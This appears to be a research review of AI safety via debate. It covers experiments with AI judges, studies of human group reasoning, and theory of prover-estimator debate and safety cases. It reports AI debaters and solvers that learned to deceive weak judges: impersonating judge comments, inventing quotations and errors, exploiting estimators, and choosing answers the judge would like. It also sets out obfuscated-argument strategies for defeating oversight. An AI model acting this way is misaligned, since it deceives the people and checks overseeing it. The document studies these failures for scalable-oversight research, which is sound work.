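Most of the judges in the later study were also much stronger. Qwen3-4B, the only judge in both studies, still did not reliably benefit from debate. This is the best evidence that the judge's ability was part of the problem, though its debaters and tasks also differed between the studies.

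Faulty test questions may have mattered as well. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench, where automatic tests decide whether a program is right. The instructions for one original task called for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January should therefore have given ten days, but the tests accepted only nine. Two debaters followed the instructions and the judge accepted both programs, so the tests marked all three wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had repaired many tasks before their trial, but a later review flagged problems in 646 of the original 1,140, so some faults probably remained. Some of the cases in which both debaters were "wrong" may therefore have been errors in the tests. The later study dropped BigCodeBench. It also replaced the earlier grid puzzles because they were too easy for the newer models.

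The format, models, questions and scoring all changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even in the earlier trial, choosing the best of four speeches improved debate on the grid puzzles, including in the one comparison that debate won (80.1% against 75.0%). Better arguments could evidently help some judges, although they made little difference on the easier programming tasks.

### Critics that learn to bluff

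These experiments used models without further training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained debaters on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. The same model wrote solutions and, as critic, attacked them in at most 150 words.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when it trained on the true answers.

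Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely saying that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, although it had given the stronger judge no extra benefit. So one criticism may be enough if the judge can check it, but a weaker judge may need someone else to point out when a criticism is false.

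Knowing the truth was also easier than demonstrating it. A critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when the experimenters rewarded it for accuracy, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unwilling to change its mind. Even a flaw in a solution doesn't settle the verdict if the judge has to decide only whether the final answer is right.

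A weak judge might do better if the AI advisers stopped competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports that the weakest judges gained 6.3% on average when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. This pattern appeared with only one of two pairs of advisers, so the result needs to be replicated. The method also depends on both advisers being willing to help.

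### What AI judges leave unknown about people

Every judge in these skill-gap experiments was an AI model, so the results don't show whether people would gain more or less from the same debates. Carro and colleagues found that people gained from debate while weaker AI models mostly didn't, but their questions were about facts rather than logic, mathematics or code.

People and models probably fail at different points. A person may notice that a program has no special rule for 0 but lose track of a long calculation, or give up before reaching the disputed step. A model can keep tracing without tiring but still misread a line. Models from one family may also follow each other's explanations more easily than a person would. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used human judges, warned that on harder questions the best arguments from both sides could be too complex for the judge,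 leaving the debate in a stalemate.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving programmers and non-programmers the same debates about code. Some critics would name an input that makes the program fail, others would make a general objection, and half of the judges could run the program. If what matters is whether judges can check an objection, many more programmers should correct their answers after seeing a failing input than after a general objection. Non-programmers should benefit much less from the failing input unless they can run the program on it.

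## Advocates who argue for an assigned answer

In most group experiments, people argue for answers they believe. Even the wrong arguments that Trouche and colleagues printed came from people who believed them. But debate researchers usually tell one debater to defend the false answer. Listeners may take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker was assigned a side, which would weaken debate whichever answer is right. Speakers may also argue less well for claims they think are false, which would help the judge.

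### The same words from a believer and a devil's advocate

From 1587 to 1983, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate who argued against candidates for sainthood. Committees have borrowed the idea by asking one member to argue against whatever the others prefer. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that this works as well as real disagreement. She describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

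In the first, which she began in 1998, people sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed an injury case by computer to agree on an award for pain and suffering. The messages each person received came from a script. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two of the others did too. The fourth member agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

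Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position, as if they had been convincing themselves that they were right.

Participants might have discounted the devil's advocate because they didn't know what that person really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, each asked by the experimenter to argue the same position. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the position and another disagreed, but they didn't know what the third believed. All four sent the same messages during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere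 dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, while none of the devil's advocates made a reliable difference, including the one known to believe the argument.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a right answer. The injury case had no right answer, and a longer list of solutions to a management problem doesn't guarantee a better choice among them. Nemeth's explanation also fits a discussion group better than a debate. She suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position, but a debate judge isn't trying to persuade the debaters.

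If judges discount assigned arguments, they should discount both sides equally, since they don't know which debater has the true answer. They would tend to keep their first answers, which would lower both the correction rate and the loss rate. There is little sign of this so far. In debates between AI systems, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment and 45% in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. Trouche and colleagues' readers, who saw sincere arguments, corrected 39% to 49%. The questions were very different, so this comparison could hide a moderate effect. A better test would give all judges the same transcripts but tell half of them that the debaters had chosen their own answers.

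### Real disagreement and right decisions

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether sincere disagreement leads to better decisions. Groups of three students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. In most groups, however, each student read about only some of these: three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

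The experimenters asked students which candidate they preferred and then formed groups that agreed or disagreed:

| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

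Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that agreed, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Groups that disagreed also talked for longer (26 minutes on average, compared with 15) and mentioned more of the facts (71%, compared with 54%). It made no difference to the groups' decisions whether two or three candidates had supporters at the start.

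Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement, but they tried to create it by giving members different facts, which doesn't reliably produce different preferences. Asking for preferences first avoids this problem, but the members who prefer the best candidate may be unusually good at weighing the facts. In a trial of the materials, only 11% of students preferred that candidate after reading the partial descriptions. Some of the difference between 26% and 62% could therefore reflect those members' ability.

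The 62% is the most relevant figure for debate, because it is how often a lone sincere advocate for the right answer prevailed. The 26% has no equivalent when the judge must choose between two answers, because if both are wrong, the judge can't pick the right one, however many useful facts the argument reveals.

Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues got a different result when they assigned each member a candidate to support. Those groups also shared more facts, but their decisions were no better. Sincere advocates can change their minds as the facts come out, while assigned advocates have to keep defending their candidate and then help make the decision. In AI debate, a separate judge decides and can use the facts without having argued for either side. This gives some reason to expect assigned advocacy to work better in AI debate than in those groups.

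### Assigned conflict compared with consensus

Assigned opposition can be better than no opposition even if it is worse than sincere disagreement. Business researchers have compared devil's advocacy, in which the opponent only criticizes a plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent also argues for an alternative. AI debate is closer to dialectical inquiry, because each debater has an answer to defend.

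Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, note that earlier research had found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better strategic decisions than groups seeking consensus. In their own study, assigned conflict seemed to make better use of members' abilities. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member would have, but consensus groups didn't. This is a modest achievement, since a group can beat its average member and still ignore its best one.

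Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research favoured both methods over relying on experts without conflict. That comparison resembles the one between debate and consultancy. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews from 1990 and 1996 that found these techniques improve group decisions, but they caution that some of the benefit could come from the structure the techniques impose on the discussion.

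In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, devil's advocacy led to better decisions but also to more ill feeling between group members, which could make them less willing to carry out the decision. A judge who works alone with two AI debaters mostly avoids this problem.

### Whether AI debaters argue better for what they believe

We can't tell whether a model is sincere from the answer it was assigned. If it believes the false answer, it can defend that answer sincerely while its opponent argues for the correct one without believing it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is partly about belief, but most debate experiments record only which answer was correct.

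In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of belief separately. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it to see whether the answers changed. They treated a stable answer as a belief and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

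All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debates and alone as consultants. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But the result could also come from the judge's opinions. Across different debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, which suggests that its own view often mattered more than the arguments. If the judge shared a debater's view on 70% of questions and ignored the arguments, the debater would win 70% of the time when arguing for its own view and 30% when arguing against it, even if it argued equally well for both. That much agreement is plausible because language models learn from similar text.

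Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing questions on which two models disagree and having each model argue for the same answer against the same opponent. If belief makes a debater more persuasive, the model that believes the answer should win more often.

Another result from Carro and colleagues makes it harder to conclude that models argue badly for claims they don't believe. They showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides. GPT-5 rated the arguments against that model's belief as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence. Both results could be right, since well-written arguments don't necessarily win debates, but this one doesn't suggest that insincere arguments are easy to recognise by their quality.

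Letting debaters choose their answers, as in the original proposal, doesn't ensure sincerity either. Carro and colleagues described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree with it, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but they rarely gave up their own view when they had no description of the judge. A debater that can guess what the judge thinks may therefore choose an answer because the judge will like it.

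### Persuading people of true and false claims

Experiments on factual claims show more directly how well AI argues for falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models were equally good at persuading unsure people of true and false claims. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' consultants had similar success with AI judges. GPT-4 was less convincing when it argued for wrong answers in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment, but newer models don't seem to have that limitation.

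In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judge could not read, debaters arguing for the right answer had an advantage. They usually had more verified quotations to support their answer. The advantage probably came from this extra evidence rather than from any difficulty models have in arguing for a wrong answer.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical style moved verdicts among 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it.

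### What debaters learn from being rewarded for winning

Training debaters can increase the advantage of arguing for the truth, or it can teach them to exploit the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found in 2024 that training made judges more accurate, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. A small Llama model debated copies of itself about stories the judge could not read, sometimes defending the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. The model earned more reward the more confident the judge was in its answer, whether or not that answer was right.

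The judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. Because training improved the arguments on both sides, accuracy could rise only if the arguments for right answers improved more than those for wrong ones. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in a similar way, judges became no more accurate.

The debater and the consultant also learned to quote the story differently. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from it. The consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though that estimate is imprecise, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with a new judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true of consultants (0.51), so some of what the consultant learned apparently worked only on the original judge.

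The gain was small, and these debaters had fixed answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver chose its own answer to a mathematics problem. Its opponent, the critic, was closer to a devil's advocate. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, correct or not. Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solver was right. By the end, it rarely conceded and complained about things like whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

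Even this insincere critic kept the judge reliable for longer. Without it, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as training went on, and the solver's accuracy rose and then declined. The critic prevented that decline, which matters more than the two-point gain in the solver's best accuracy. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

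Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also told a solver to deceive by giving wrong answers. At first it did so clumsily, sometimes mentioning in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it eventually reached about the same accuracy as a solver without the instruction. The researchers suspect that solving a problem correctly was the easier way to win.

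This is some of the best evidence that rewards for winning can favour honesty, but the result depended on the solver being free to change its answer. A debater assigned a false answer can't change it and can only get better at defending it. The critic couldn't gain by changing sides either. When the experimenters weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't stop this. The judge often believed the critic, though the solver's accuracy still improved.

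In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer messages until it won almost every exchange. The 150-word limit prevented this, but it also left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Advisers who can change their minds

A model doesn't have to keep defending a wrong answer if its job is to help find the right one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests a procedure based on this idea. Two AI advisers look for the claim or step on which their disagreement depends. In each turn, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. Once they agree or have taken five turns, a weaker model gives the final answer.

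The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. On each, exactly one of the two advisers had initially given the right answer. In the debate condition, both advisers had to keep defending their first answers. The figures below are averages over three sets of questions and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Advisers | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser alone |
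|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points overall. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 19.6% to 49.2%, but picking one of the two advisers' answers at random would have given 50%. The judge could therefore have gained that much just by learning which two answers to choose between.

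Each debater defended an answer it had reached itself, so assigning debaters false answers can't have caused this failure. The judges were weak and the questions were hard, so the judges may not have been able to tell which argument was better.

Cooperation didn't always help. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers, judges did slightly better reading two separate cases than when the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement. Across both pairs of advisers, a judge who always accepted the better adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than judges were with disagreement resolution. The judge would need to know which adviser is better, but developers could find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

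The published data show how readily each adviser changed its mind. The next table treats the advisers like debate judges and gives the share of turns in which they switched while they still disagreed:

| Adviser | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

An adviser's willingness to reconsider is useful only if the adviser responds differently to good and bad arguments. GPT-4o gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its changes of mind provided almost no information about which answer was correct. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to switch when it was wrong, which helps explain why disagreement resolution worked better for its pair.

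The judges also checked very little. When the advisers agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. This was sensible in an experiment with honest advisers, since the judge usually couldn't have solved the problem alone. But it means the advisers effectively decided the answer, and if they shared a mistake, nobody would argue against it.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that advisers are generally honest and suggests that a dishonest model would threaten both procedures to a similar extent. That is probably right if both advisers are dishonest and cooperate. If only one is dishonest, debate has an advantage because the honest adviser keeps arguing until the end. An honest adviser that can change its answer may be talked out of it, as GPT-4o often was even without a dishonest partner. The judge would then see both advisers agree and have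 little reason to look further.

Opposition may matter even more during training. If developers reward advisers whenever the judge accepts their shared answer, both can gain by agreeing on a plausible but false one. When one adviser's gain is the other's loss, one of them always has a reason to expose a false answer. The disagreement-resolution experiment involved no training, so it didn't test how cooperative advisers would respond to such a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried allowing draws in a few preliminary debates and found that training worked no better than without a critic.

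## Arguments too long for the judge to check

The card problem, the bat-and-ball problem and the puzzle about Linda each have a winning argument that takes less than a minute to state, but many questions for advanced AI need longer arguments. Working out whether a large program is safe to run can take thousands of steps, more than a judge can read in an hour. The honest debater could summarise them, but the judge would have to trust the summary, and a dishonest debater can write one that reads just as well.

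Irving and colleagues designed debate to handle arguments too long for the judge to check. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle the remaining point, as in their example of counting primes.

### From 1,000 steps to one

Suppose a shop's ledger has 1,000 entries. Alice says the closing balance is €48,290 and Bob says it is €48,200. The judge has time to check one sum.

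Alice first has to state the balance after entry 500. Bob has added up the entries himself and gets the same figure, so the mistake must come later. Alice then states the balance after entry 750. Bob's figure is €90 lower, so the mistake is in entries 501 to 750. Each round halves the number of disputed entries, and ten rounds are enough to reach a single entry, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Both debaters put the balance before that entry at €30,150. The entry is a sale of €85. Alice says the new balance is €30,325, while Bob says it is €30,235. The judge adds €85 to €30,150 and rules for Bob.

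Alice can't hide the error by changing the balances she states along the way. She starts from a figure both debaters accept and ends with a wrong one, so at some entry her figures must go from right to wrong. If her total had been right, she could have defended any entry Bob picked. The judge checks only the entry Bob picks, not the other 999, and relies on him to find an error if there is one.

Arguments in words can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate in which one debater defends a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, so the defender traces the function line by line. The reviewer disputes one line, which uses a library of existing code. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer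 replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the program.

### How little the judge has to read

The debaters can also skip the rounds of halving by using cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step at once and Bob names one that he says is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to count how many bits (yes-or-no symbols) the judge must read.

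They treat the argument as a computation made of *s* simple steps, each of which turns two bits into one. The judge reads log₂(*s*) bits to learn which step Bob has named, then Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. The total is

log₂(*s*) + 3,

or about 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million. There is little room for improvement. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits. More generally, for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

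The result is about reading, so it doesn't show how long a person would need to check an argument. Checking one step of a legal argument could take an afternoon. The result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters can compute anything, so Bob always knows which step to name.

### Trying it with people

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were human. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

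Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the debate away from their weak points, so Barnes and Christiano made the rules stricter. Each debater had to list separate claims, the debate continued on just one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. A dishonest debater could make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under dispute. If the debaters are AI models, developers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose a convenient meaning. Barnes and Christiano call this cross-examination too, though its purpose is to expose inconsistency, not to save the judge's time. For human debates, they suggested instead questioning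 a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

These rules didn't solve what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which both sides know there must be a mistake but neither knows where it is.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing a factor, and nobody in the debate can find one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why finding the factors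 is so hard. They found no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments in their physics problems.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F", which together imply F. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false: the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which to attack. The dishonest debater can then split both claims in a similar way, giving four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false.

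If Bob has to guess which half to challenge each time, he reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024 on average. A dishonest Alice therefore wins almost as often as an honest one, who would win every time, so the judge can learn almost nothing from a single debate about whether Alice is honest. Bob would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching a dishonest Alice.

The real debates were messier, but the margins were similarly small. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees of questions. Each tree had around 30 questions with less than half of it filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was whether something was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side.

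Obfuscation breaks the last of Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions, because the member with the right answer can't demonstrate it. The judge may still be able to recognise the mistake if someone points to it. The children who solved the stamp problem but couldn't explain what was wrong with the popular answer may have been in a similar position to that member.

Debate should therefore correct far fewer judges when the honest debater knows only that the conclusion is false than when they also know where the argument goes wrong. Researchers could test this by planting an error in a long argument and telling only some of the honest debaters where it is.

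One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. This would help if the reasons for suspicion are easy to explain. But a physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have turned out badly, and a layperson has no way to check that experience. Barnes and Christiano make the broader point that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many more things than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

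### Asking for probabilities instead of the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her case into a few sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. She breaks that sub-claim into parts, Bob gives new probabilities, and they repeat the process until the judge decides the last sub-claim.

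Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong, and the number of points depends on the size of the error. Before the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and what his probabilities for its parts imply. Alice also gets points at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

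Take the argument with 1,024 final claims, one of which is false. Bob says that Alice's conclusion is certainly false, that each half of her argument is 50% likely to be true, and that each quarter is 75% likely. By the last step, he gives the remaining claim a probability of 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%. It is nearly always true, so his estimate is nearly always a little low. If Alice says so, her average gain at that step is

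(1,023/1,024 × 1/1,024) − (1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024) = 0.

Under the old rules, Alice would have won almost every time. She could still gain an advantage if she knew which claim was false and Bob didn't. The proof addresses this by giving Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice and letting him use her abilities, so she knows nothing useful that he doesn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice knows the right answer, and can correctly answer every sub-claim in a suitable argument for it, she can guarantee herself a certain minimum average score whatever Bob does. They also prove that however Alice plays, some strategy for Bob holds her average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best over many questions by answering correctly, though she may still score higher with a false answer in any one debate. This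 conclusion assumes that training finds the best strategies.

### Which arguments survive

"Suitable" here means what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. Suppose each of Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims is wrong by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is small, small errors are unlikely to change the conclusion.

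Suppose Alice has a sound proof with 1,000 steps, and a dishonest Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which. He then gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, which is only 0.1 percentage points too low. Together, his estimates imply that the proof fails, but Alice can gain very little by exposing the error in any one of them. The protocol can't tell her proof from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both, which is safe but discards a correct answer.

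*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two claims about what most studies in a field show. These claims depend on their parts to different degrees. The table also includes the 1,000-step proof. Its last column shows how many randomly chosen parts Bob must check to have a 95% chance of finding a false one if the conclusion is false.

| Alice's argument | Parts that must be false if the conclusion is false | Checks needed |
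|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | At least 17 of the 66 | 10 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | At least 1 of the 50 | 48 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are right | At least 1 of the 1,000 | 950 |

Li and colleagues turn this into a simpler protocol. Bob gives no probabilities. If Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts, he points this out and she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. He has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which part is false. The protocol's guarantee holds for every question, not just on average like the 2025 guarantee.

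If the argument has *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs roughly ρᵈ debates to be fairly sure of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For the 1,000-step proof, halving gives ρ = 2 and *d* = 10, so Bob needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, and checking every step would be about as quick. Better debate rules therefore won't solve the problem for long arguments unless the honest debater has some other way to find the mistake, as Bob did with the ledger.

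Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical claims as formal proofs that a computer checks, and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

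There is much less evidence about whether models can learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on questions about long stories, and larger AI models decided the final claims. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped saying anything informative. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation, because training may fail to find the strategies that the theory recommends. Their worry is reasonable, but a trial with such small models can't show how capable ones would behave. The stories were also a poor test of long arguments, because a few sentences are often enough to settle a question about them.

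### When the judge gets the last step wrong

Every debate protocol needs someone to decide the final question correctly. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm because they tend to even out over many debates in training, but mistakes that people make consistently are more dangerous.

Suppose judges get 1% of possible final questions wrong, and always the same ones. If debates ended on a random question, 1% of verdicts would be wrong. But Alice decides how to break up her argument, so training rewards her for ending on one of the questions that judges get wrong. An invalid inference with a believable conclusion would be a good choice, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they find believable (belief bias). Asking several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

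In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed letting Bob overrule the human answer on a small fraction ε of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice could then win only if her argument would still hold when people were wrong on any fraction ε of the questions. Bob's rule for which answers to overrule would be too long to write down, so the debate uses a saved copy of Bob instead. Alice and Bob can ask the copy about each question as it comes up, and resetting the copy each time keeps its rule consistent. The organisers of the debate also test the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too often.

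It is unclear which questions that sample should come from. Trained debaters could end up asking very strange questions, and people who are rarely wrong about ordinary questions may be wrong about those more often. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the true answers. One reply was to compare quick human answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take longer. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this sets ε by the system's usefulness rather than by how often people are wrong.

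The same commenter worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter for the topic. A long chain of reasoning would be especially vulnerable, because Bob could defeat it by overruling a single step. Irving's proposal and the stability condition therefore both favour arguments with enough independent support to survive some mistakes.

### What a safety case would have to assume

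A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that a company trains through debate and uses internally for AI research. The agent works in an isolated data centre, and UK AISI assumes it would have to make many harmful mistakes to cause a disaster. The company also keeps training the agent on the agent's new work so that its error rate doesn't rise over time.

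Beyond that setting, the sketch depends on three main assumptions. First, the models must not hold back winning strategies during training, because training can't reward strategies they never try. Second, the protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments from winning. UK AISI had prover-estimator debate in mind, which needs stable arguments. Third, people must answer the final questions reliably enough, and so must any model that imitates them to save time.

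UK AISI didn't think its safety case for debate was strong with existing techniques. It listed no evidence for stability and expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Researchers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they know the right answers, but people may make different mistakes in fields where nobody can check. UK AISI also noted that a prover could define a word differently in different sub-claims, so that each one looks right on its own. Questioning saved copies of the prover would expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.

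In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question whether narrowing always leads to something a person can decide. In safety research, it may end with a question on which experts disagree, such as how much they can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Narrowing still helps if that question is easier than the original one.

Their other concern is how to recombine the answers. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million times. If the papers all rest on the same doubtful assumption, all ten could be misleading one time in five. A judge who checks a single paper wouldn't notice the difference. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say how the sub-claims depend on one another, but the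 proven limit on the computing he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so this is practical only for a few sub-claims at a time.

### How much of this people have tried

Group experiments are most informative about the last step, when the judge decides a short final question. Most people who had failed to solve Amir and colleagues' loop puzzle could recognise a correct solution, so human judges are well suited to deciding a narrow point that they can trace for themselves. But a short question can still be hard, as invalid syllogisms about everyday facts were for Massolo and Traversi's groups.

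Group reasoning experiments don't test what happens when a debate narrows a long argument to one step. Members of a group can ask about any step they doubt and come back to it later, but a debate judge sees only the step the debaters arrive at. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, whoever wins that step wins the debate, so the judge doesn't have to understand how it bears on the original question. That is enough to reward a debater in training, but someone who has to act on the answer may not be persuaded by seeing that one step is correct. Correction rates from group discussions can't show whether they would be.

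In Barnes and Christiano's debates, people went through several rounds of narrowing, but the report describes how the debates went wrong and doesn't measure how often judges were right. UK AISI noted in 2025 that most debate experiments since then had asked questions about stories and involved little narrowing. In Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate, AI models replaced the human judge.

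## One judge or several

Nearly all the debates described so far had a single judge. Developers could instead show the same debate to several people and count their votes, or let them talk it over first. Voting without discussion keeps judges from misleading one another, but discussion lets a judge who has noticed something important tell the others.

### When a majority beats one judge

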